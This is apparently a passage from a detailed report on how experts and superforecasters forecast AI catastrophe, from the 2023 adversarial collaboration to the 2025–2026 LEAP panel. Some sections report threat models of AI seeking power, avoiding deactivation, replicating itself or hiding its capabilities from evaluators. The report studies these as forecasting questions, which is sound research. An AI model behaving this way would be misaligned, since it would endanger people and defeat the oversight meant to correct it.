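At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction from AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, whether through misuse, accidents or AI with the wrong goals. The table shows each group's median probability that one of these would happen in each period.

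| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group put the chance of a bad outcome at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. (The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than 30% because the median answers came from different people.) The concerned group expected most of the risk this century, while the skeptics expected most of it later. But the skeptics' estimated risk per year was highest between 2100 and 2200, at about 0.12 percentage points, and much lower afterward.

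In her conversation with Karger (Rodriguez and Harris), Luisa Rodriguez took this to mean that the skeptics weren't confident things would go well and mainly thought they would take longer to go badly. That is partly right, since one skeptic said his view of existential risk would be very different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. But the thousand-year comparison changes both the deadline and the outcomes that count, and the wider set of outcomes affects the ratio more than the later deadline does.

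The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 is 167 times the skeptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, the ratio is 35 / 7.6, or about 4.6. Extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 40 / 30, or about 1.3. Widening the outcomes therefore divides the ratio by about 36, and extending the deadline divides it by only about 3.5, though changing the deadline first might give a different split. The groups came close to agreeing mainly because they were now also forecasting misery and large losses of life, which the skeptics thought much more likely than existential catastrophe.

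Misuse probably accounted for much of the skeptics' concern. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 2%. According to Karger, the concerned group was more confident that people would be thriving in 2100 if powerful AI had been deployed without killing everyone. The skeptics gave lower probabilities to both extinction and a very good outcome.

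### Dangerous goals, survivors and society's response

Participants gave separate probabilities for three ways in which AI might cause extinction by 2100.

| Extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Humans use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

Doubt about AI capability should lower all three estimates, because people who wanted to destroy humanity with AI would also need a very capable system. The groups disagreed far more about AI acting on its own, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about what AI would try to do. The comparison isn't decisive, since an AI might need greater abilities to act alone than to assist a human plan.

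The skeptics accepted that an AI could develop dangerous goals but saw no strong reason to expect them. They argued that an AI could have an enormous variety of goals, and that human extinction would help achieve few of them. One thought a superintelligent AI might be as happy doing pure mathematics as killing people. Others said that deception and violence take resources and often make a system worse at its task, so training might not favor them. They also expected AI trained on human data to pick up human values.

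The concerned group replied that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal could still be dangerous. An AI whose only goal was to add money to a bank account might treat people as a threat to its plans, or use up resources they needed to live. This is the instrumental convergence argument, which many of the experts in Field's survey didn't know. Several members added that training on human data might produce human-like behavior without human-like motives, and that the difference might appear only in unfamiliar situations. The skeptics had read these arguments and thought they showed only that such an AI was possible.

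The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The organizers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The skeptics' median was 1%, eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was 32%, only 1.6 times theirs. The skeptics evidently thought that such a disaster would usually leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. One concerned participant argued that an AI willing to kill 60% of people would probably not care about sparing the rest. The concerned group's median was 32 times the skeptics' on this question, compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe, so the prospect of survivors explains some of the gap, but the groups still disagreed widely about whether AI would kill most people at all.

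The groups also disagreed about how society would respond. The skeptics thought AI would cause visible trouble before it could threaten humanity, and that people would then regulate it, improve its safeguards or shut it down. The concerned group thought competition between companies and countries would push developers to take risks even after such warnings. This disagreement can depend on beliefs about capability, since coming to expect faster progress might by itself make someone less confident in regulation.

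### A slow world and long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues think many of these disagreements come from broader differences in how the two groups view the future. The skeptics usually started by assuming that the world changes slowly and that complicated predictions fail. The concerned group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both groups said that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics applied this to the claim that AI will end hundreds of thousands of years of human survival, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

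A member of the concerned group described the contrast as one between "default success" and "default failure". Skeptics tend to assume that humanity will survive unless a whole chain of failures occurs, so they multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong. With five steps at 25% each (the numbers in both examples are invented), the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Concerned people tend to assume that humanity will die out unless a whole chain of successes occurs, so they multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right. With three steps at 90% each, the chance of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, and the risk is 27%. These results are close to the two groups' initial medians, and neither calculation contains a mistake or depends on an unusual forecast of AI capability.

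The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the skeptics wanted real examples of dangerous behavior by AI. When the organizers looked for cruxes, they found that each group cared more about whether people who shared its way of reasoning would change their minds than about whether the other side's experts would.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement questioned whether this is a general difference in outlook. One wrote that the concerned participants might trust long arguments only about AI, and so could be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that they needed long arguments because they were predicting a break with history, whereas a skeptic could say that nothing like it had ever happened. A reply agreed but said this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, since long and complicated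 arguments about the future are usually wrong. The Institute would like to test whether the same people trust theoretical arguments in other debates.

If the difference is general, the skeptics' belief in slow change may explain both their 2450 date and their low risk estimate. Persuading a skeptic to accept an earlier date might then lower their confidence in slow change, or it might leave their risk estimate unchanged. The study doesn't show which would happen, because it didn't experimentally change anyone's long-range view of AI capability.

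Personality might also play a part. The skeptics spent more time on each question, met deadlines more often and answered more emails, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Nobody measured either trait, and the skeptics' extra time could just as well come from superforecasters' habits or lighter workloads.

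### Reliability of the forecasts

Rosenberg and colleagues warn that nobody has shown they can forecast technological change this far ahead. Many participants called their own answers speculative, and one skeptic said he considered such long-range forecasts very unreliable. A date such as 2450 is best read as "not for a very long time".

Participants may also have misjudged what would change their minds. The concerned group often expected particular policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of its members lowered theirs during the project because policymakers were paying more attention to AI. Participants may have misjudged their reactions to advances in AI as well, so a skeptic who expected to stay at 0.12% after seeing powerful AI might instead give a much higher estimate.

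The two groups were small and chosen for their disagreement, so their medians don't represent superforecasters or AI safety researchers in general. Estimates also varied within each group. The most worried skeptic's final estimate was 2%, close to the least worried concerned participant's 2.4%, while other skeptics gave estimates thousands of times lower. Several skeptics objected to being called skeptics and said they were worried about AI too. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

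## Measuring which questions would change minds about AI risk

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about AI risk. The organizers scored each question on how much its answer would change one person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and on how much it would narrow the gap between two people's estimates. The best question would narrow a typical gap by about 5%, and most questions about AI capability scored much lower.

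Rosenberg and colleagues started from about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. For every question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was.

### Value of information

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer. Let p be the person's current risk estimate, q the chance of a yes, p₁ the estimate after a yes and p₀ the estimate after a no. The organizers didn't ask for p₀ but calculated it, because a consistent person's later estimates must average back to the current one:

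p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

Anyone who expects to become more worried whatever the answer is should already be more worried. The rule also exposes contradictions. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can't give an event a 10% chance and say that it would raise their estimate to 50%, because a 10% chance of a 50% risk already makes the overall risk at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 of 647 sets of forecasts, six for contradictions like this and seven because the implied p₀ was exactly 0% or 100%.

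They measured the size of each change with a formula called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(new, old) = new × log(new / old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) / (1 − old))

VOI is the average size of the two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities:

VOI = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p)

Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write the same quantity as the expected fall in a person's uncertainty:

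VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the probability is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce entropy to zero, so no question can have a VOI above H(p). Dividing a question's VOI by H(p) gives the "percent of maximum", its VOI as a share of the oracle's.

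This scale makes the two groups comparable. With base-10 logarithms, which match the published figures, the maximum raw VOI is 0.24 for someone at 25% and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. On the raw scale, almost any question scores near zero for a skeptic, who has little uncertainty to remove.

Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples:

| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 25% | 1% |
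| Chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the later estimates | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Percent of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Each set of numbers averages back to that person's starting estimate. The concerned person's estimate would move much further in percentage points, but answering the skeptic's question would remove a larger share of a much smaller uncertainty. The examples illustrate how informative participants found their own best question, for which the median was 5.29% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics.

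### Value of discrimination

Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to a pair of people. It measures the disagreement between their estimates, a and b, by adding the divergence in both directions:

gap(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

VOD is the current gap minus the expected gap once both know the answer:

VOD = gap(a, b) − g × gap(a₁, b₁) − (1 − g) × gap(a₀, b₀)

Two people usually disagree about the probability that a question will resolve yes, so g is a compromise between their estimates. It is calculated by converting each person's probability into odds (20% becomes 0.25), multiplying the two odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, meaning the pair should end up closer together, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative, meaning they should end up further apart. A perfect question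 would leave no disagreement, so the maximum VOD is the current gap, and dividing VOD by that gap gives its percent of maximum.

If the common explanation of low risk estimates is right, people who disagree about the risk mostly disagree about what AI will do, rather than how dangerous that would be. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused "transformative" economic growth by 2030 and at less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. The VOD of the growth question would then be 99.3% of the maximum.

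No real question came close. The strongest convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar evaluator would find dangerous autonomous capabilities by the end of 2030. A yes requires leading AI models to be able to plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The organizers calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. By percent of maximum, the median pair was a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

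| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |

The compromise chance of a yes is 22.2%. With these numbers, VOD is 5.35% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the original gap of 22.7 points and get an expected gap of 21.48. Averaging the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7. The results differ because VOD measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Either way, learning the answer should reduce the gap by only about one point.

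Blake's estimate would hardly change. A yes would raise Yael's estimate and widen the gap. But a no is more likely and would lower Yael's estimate, so on average the gap would narrow.

### The highest-scoring questions

The table gives median scores as percentages of the maximum. A positive VOD means the gap should narrow. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD |
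|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 2.43% | 0% | −10.33% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other | 2.04% | 0% | 2.11% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
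| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.38% | 0.04% | 2.01% |
| An AI sways an election on its own initiative | 0.09% | 0.03% | −0.04% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% | 0% |

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power or acting against people. This fits the skeptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that nobody has yet seen AI behave in the feared way. However, the ranking of the skeptics' questions depends on the scale. The evaluators question ranked eighth for them by raw value of information (VOI) but second by percent of maximum.

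Each group's top question was whether people who reason like its members would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who forecast the question about alignment researchers would not change their own estimate at all if those researchers became less worried. One explained that the researchers think so differently from him that he wouldn't necessarily follow them. The top questions probably reflect evidence that nobody can specify yet, rather than deference to peers. If people the participants trust have changed their minds by 2030, something convincing has presumably happened. The questions' high scores don't show whether that evidence would concern capability or something else.

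### Capability milestones and economic growth

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | VOI, concerned | VOI, skeptics | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 0.48% | 0% | −1.01% |
| A robot assembles a complicated model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 0.46% | 0% | 2.81% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 0.40% | 0.03% | 1.58% |
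| AI solves one of several famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% | −1.64% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 0.20% | 0% | 0.74% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 0.06% | 0% | 1.43% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
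| US economic growth averages 4% a year or more | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |

For the median skeptic, nearly all of these milestones had a value of information (VOI) of zero. If the skeptics' risk estimates were low because they doubted near-term progress, seeing AI pass such milestones should raise those estimates. Their answers suggest that they could see AI become much more capable by 2030 without thinking it more likely to end humanity.

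Some questions scored zero because of the milestone chosen. Several participants noted that the US economy had already grown at about 4% a year in the 1980s and late 1990s, so a repeat would reveal little about AI. A question about whether researchers would publish examples of instrumental convergence also scored zero, although both groups thought the concept mattered. Participants expected such examples to be easy to produce, and the concerned group gave a 65% chance that they would be published.

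The skeptics' estimates also depended on the pace of AI. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level, the median skeptic's estimate would halve, from 0.10% to 0.05%. This is the deadline effect from the first section. The question still had a low VOI because the skeptics gave such a fall only a 5% chance.

Skeptics' low odds of a yes also reduced the value of information (VOI) of the evaluators question for them. The median skeptic gave a yes a 1% chance, compared with 25% in the concerned group. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the skeptics' VOI with the concerned group's odds, the median rose about 120-fold. The skeptics' doubt that AI will have these capabilities by 2030 therefore helps keep their risk estimates low, but removing it would not bring them near the concerned group. After a yes, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1%, while the concerned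 group's median would be 25%. The ratio between the two estimates would fall from 250 to 25, but the gap in percentage points would barely change.

### Why an important question can leave the gap open

If two people agree on the chance of a yes, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer, even if it would change both their estimates a lot. Each person's possible later estimates average to their current one, so the expected gap between them is at least as large as the current gap. If Blake had shared Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, for example, the expected gap would have been 0.315 × 30.3 + 0.685 × 19.2, or 22.7 points, the same as before. The expected gap can't shrink on the logarithmic scale either. The two groups gave AI coding a 65% and a 70% chance, so a question about it could do little to narrow their expected disagreement.

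When two people disagree about an AI capability, learning who was right can bring their estimates of AI risk closer together. Riley, a concerned participant, gave the evaluators question a 55% chance of a yes, and Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%. Learning the answer should remove 23% of their disagreement about risk. Most of this expected convergence comes from a no, which would lower Riley's risk estimate from 30% to about 24%. A yes would raise Flint's only from 1.10% to 1.30%.

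The same reasoning explains many divergent cruxes. The skeptics usually gave an event lower odds than the concerned group did, so the compromise odds put more weight on the event not happening than the concerned group would. If the event is a bad sign, the concerned group becomes less worried when it doesn't happen, and the gap between the groups should narrow. If the event is hopeful, such as a solution to alignment, the concerned group becomes more worried when it doesn't happen, and the gap should widen. Largely for this reason, US adoption of at least four of twelve proposed AI policies had a VOD of −7.10%. The concerned group gave it a 65% chance and the skeptics 15%.

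For the question about alignment researchers, the median pair was Riley and a skeptic called Claire, whose estimate was one in a billion. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't change her estimate either way. The compromise chance is a little under 5%, so the expected gap between the two grows from 30 points to about 33. A divergent crux need not push two people in opposite directions, since here only Riley's estimate would change.

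People sometimes react in opposite directions, even within one group. A skeptic called Gus would go from 0.5% to 5% if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities, because that would mean developers were building AI that is hard to control. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%, ending up less worried than Gus. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system powerful enough to have these capabilities would probably hide them, so a successful demonstration would most likely come from an aligned one.

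The question of whether economic growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2070 divided participants in the same way. It was the concerned group's most informative question, at 8.93% of the maximum, but it scored only 0.02% among the skeptics, and its VOD was −5.34%. Across both groups, ten people would become more worried after such growth, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. Vincent, in the concerned group, would put the risk at 60% after a yes and 13.9% after a no, because AI that useful would probably also be powerful enough to do great harm. Stella, in the same group, would put it at 1% after a yes and 19.8% after a no. She would take a yes as proof that people had learned to control AI, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control.

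### Reliability of the scores

With only 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers can reorder the list. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues drew many random samples of 11 from each group, allowing repeats, and ranked the questions again each time. The concerned group's top two questions, on growth and on alignment researchers, stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of samples, but the order of most of the rest was largely due to chance.

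Conditional forecasts can be unstable. Participants twice considered a question about two AI disasters, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would raise their risk estimate to 37% if both disasters happened. In the one-hour version, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, so the same event would now lower the estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

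People may also picture different events when they read the same question. A skeptic may imagine evaluators finding the dangerous capabilities in a system that barely meets the criteria, while a concerned participant imagines one that governments can't turn off. They might react more alike to the same real system than their forecasts imply. According to the essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting*, people who disagree often see the world differently, so a question central to one person's view may have no obvious place in another's.

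The low scores could also mean that participants failed to find the best questions. CruxBench suggests that this is hard. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models propose cruxes for 293 prediction market questions, and measured how far the market's probability moved when each crux was settled. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. This method measures actual changes in belief rather than people's predictions of their own reactions, but it can't check forecasts about 2100 in the same way.

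Two other limits matter more for beliefs about capability. Participants judged each question separately, so the scores don't show how much their views would change if several capabilities appeared together, and adding the scores would count overlapping evidence twice. The near-term questions stop at 2030, but many skeptics expected dangerous AI only after 2100, so a question about capabilities in 2080 might explain much more of the disagreement.

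### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for informative questions by individually interviewing 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Each person named events, often at successive dates, that would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The result is a tree in which each branch shows the estimated risk if an event does or doesn't happen. The interviewers didn't ask for timelines directly, but people who expected faster progress generally seemed to see more risk.

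The team wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight skeptical superforecasters who had taken part in the 2023 collaboration rated the most promising of these, alongside popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

| Question | Source | Average VOI, percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
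| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Platforms | 0.14% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. For superforecasters, the most informative questions were again about concrete harm, and those about well-known capability milestones were of little use. On average, a machine passing the Turing test would multiply their risk estimate by only 1.1. Deep learning revenue was an exception, and its high score suggests that an economic question can matter to skeptics if it tracks AI more closely than overall growth does.

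McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, who leaned more toward questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. A yes to one question, about AI making purchases on its own, would multiply the experts' average risk estimate by 1.6 and leave the superforecasters' unchanged. Only four to six experts answered each question, and one extreme answer can dominate even an average of eight answers. The superforecasters' ratings also don't independently support the 2023 results, because they came from some of the same people. The Institute opened four of the most informative questions to public forecasts on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

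### The first answers

By late 2026, the 2023 questions have begun to resolve. The first is the mathematics question, a capability milestone that the AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appears to settle as a yes. Both groups had thought a yes unlikely by 2030, but their own forecasts imply that it should make almost no difference to their risk estimates. The skeptics' median estimate was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no. The concerned group's median was 20% for a yes and 23.75% for a no.

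Most of the top-ranked questions are still open. They could resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until their deadlines. The evaluators question is expected to matter mainly by making the concerned group less worried if the dangerous capabilities have not appeared, and this may not happen until the end of 2030.

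## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

In 2022, superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) later than AI experts did. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing survey, the two groups now give nearly the same dates. If their earlier disagreement about risk came mainly from different timelines, it should have become much smaller.

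### Who is on the panel

The organizers started LEAP in June 2025 and plan to continue it through 2028, with new questions roughly every month. The panel has 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and the public sample answer the same questions.

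Many of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup. LEAP's experts are a broader group, and worry about AI probably had less influence on who joined, although some of the panel's policy experts work at organizations that focus on advanced AI.

The experts disagree a great deal among themselves. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in the expert forecasts from the first three waves into two parts:

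total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's averages

The first term measures how unsure each person is, and the second measures how much people's forecasts differ. Suppose one expert's forecast for some event centers on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. Both terms then equal 100, so each is half of the total. Murphy and colleagues found a roughly even split like this across all their questions.

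Profession explains little of the disagreement. The organizers compared the four kinds of expert on questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed much more than the groups did. The top quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave 30% or less. (AI solved one in September 2026.) Two groups can therefore have the same median timeline even when their members' timelines differ by decades.

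### Capability forecasts in Wave 8

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI means a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

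The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists also estimated when this agreement would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The experts' timeline, in the sense of the first section, is about 2057. The year 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. For the overall chance of AGI to reach 50%, the chance given agreement must reach 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the superforecasters' is slightly higher. These results are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

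In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 46%. The superforecasters' probability seems to have doubled since then, while the experts' has changed little. But the two studies used different tests for AGI, and only five AI experts answered the 2022 question.

For nearer milestones, the superforecasters now expect slightly faster progress than the experts do. Their median year for AI to reach 80% success on METR's eight-hour software tasks is 2028, and the experts' is 2030. In the first three waves, the experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups differed.

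Some of this movement came from the same people revising their forecasts. In Waves 1 and 8, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Among the 264 people who completed both waves, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months.

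Of the panelists who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

People who raised their estimates of AI's impact may expect more good, more harm or both, so these changes don't show what happened to their risk estimates. The impact question was the first that the panel answered twice. If the organizers also repeat their questions about catastrophe, they could check whether the people who raised their impact estimates became more worried.

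### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

One of the panel's best-known capability results, from Wave 1, is harder to interpret than it first appeared. The organizers described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review at the level of a good PhD student and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely solves difficult problems in a new way.
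- The moderate scenario lies between the other two.
- In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently develops new cures for cancer.

All three describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The organizers then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. The organizers' first announcement reported the 23% as the chance the average expert gave the rapid scenario.

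A critic objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress and that respondents had no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the closest match, so "slow" also covered worlds with less progress than it described. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree this much about the present may give the same answer about 2030 while expecting quite different things.

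The other objection was that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance to an unmistakable burst of AI progress before 2030 and a 49% chance to almost no progress. They might answer 100%, because everyone would choose "rapid" in the likelier case, or 51%, the average share of votes across both cases. It's unclear from the question which number to report.

Even if everyone reports an average, the answer equals a probability only if panelists would all agree on what had happened. Let P be the chance that progress is really rapid, s the share who would choose "rapid" if it is, and t the share who would choose it if it isn't:

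predicted share = P × s + (1 − P) × t

With invented values of 90% for s and 10% for t, a predicted share of 23% corresponds to a P of only about 16%.

By early December 2025, the organizers had corrected the report and the announcement. They now write that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The author who replied still defended the question, partly because it lets the organizers reward accuracy by comparing each forecast with the panel's later vote. This method resembles the reciprocal scoring used in the 2022 tournament.

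The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on the panel's later opinion, but it asked for the probability that more than half would agree, so the 80% is a probability. The date may still be later than the arrival of AGI. Someone who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040 and panelists to argue about it for five years should answer 2045.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a related complaint about Wave 5 (February 2026), in which superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them on a forecasting benchmark. It argues that the organizers' short post made the superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in how they compare with AI's.

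### Risk estimates in Wave 9

The dispute doesn't affect the panel's overall estimates of catastrophe. The organizers collected these between May 19 and June 10, 2026, without asking anyone to assume a scenario. As in the tournament, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and an AI catastrophe is one that AI directly causes.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the experts' median estimates:

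| Deadline | AI catastrophe | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | – |
| 2050 | 2% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 were 5% among AI experts and 0.73% among superforecasters. The panel's 2% is proportionally about midway between them. Later timelines can explain only a little of the drop from the earlier experts' figure. Experts' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 fell only from 46% to about 40%, which would lower a 5% catastrophe estimate to 4.3% if experts considered AGI as dangerous as before.

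The different choice of experts is a more likely reason. The requirement that AI directly cause the deaths may also have led some people to exclude a war in which AI played a part. Experts may have become less worried, but two samples of different people can't establish that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives median estimates of catastrophe only for the experts, so the most direct comparison with the superforecasters is missing. A common explanation for the superforecasters' low estimates is that they expected AGI to arrive late. If they think AGI is as dangerous as their 2022 counterparts did, and only their timelines have changed, doubling the chance of AGI by 2050 should double their estimate of catastrophe from 0.73% to about 1.5%. The experts' estimate would then be about 1.4 times theirs, compared with nearly seven times in 2022. A superforecaster median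 still near 0.7% would suggest that late timelines were not the reason for the low estimates.

Even a ratio close to 1 would not show that agreement about timelines had led to agreement about risk, because much of the narrowing would come from the experts' lower estimate, which probably reflects who they are.

The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about larger disasters, but they gave a higher chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050, at 70% compared with the experts' 62%. Assuming such an event happens, both groups gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Panelists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

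This agreement implies little about the groups' views on catastrophe, because the two events differ so much in scale. More than 10% of humanity is over 800 million people. Any AI catastrophe would also count as a major harm event, so dividing 2% by 62% gives a roughly 3% chance of catastrophe given at least one major harm event by 2050. Superforecasters could accept the 62% and still put this conditional chance at a tenth of the experts' figure. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration held a similar view, since they expected AI to cause visible trouble but thought people would respond to it.

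Language models give higher estimates than the panel's experts. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that four leading models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the 2022 tournament, the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risk estimates than the rest. The models don't fit that pattern, even though they forecast about as well as superforecasters on short-range questions. Nobody can yet check their accuracy on catastrophes.

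### Reasons for high and low estimates

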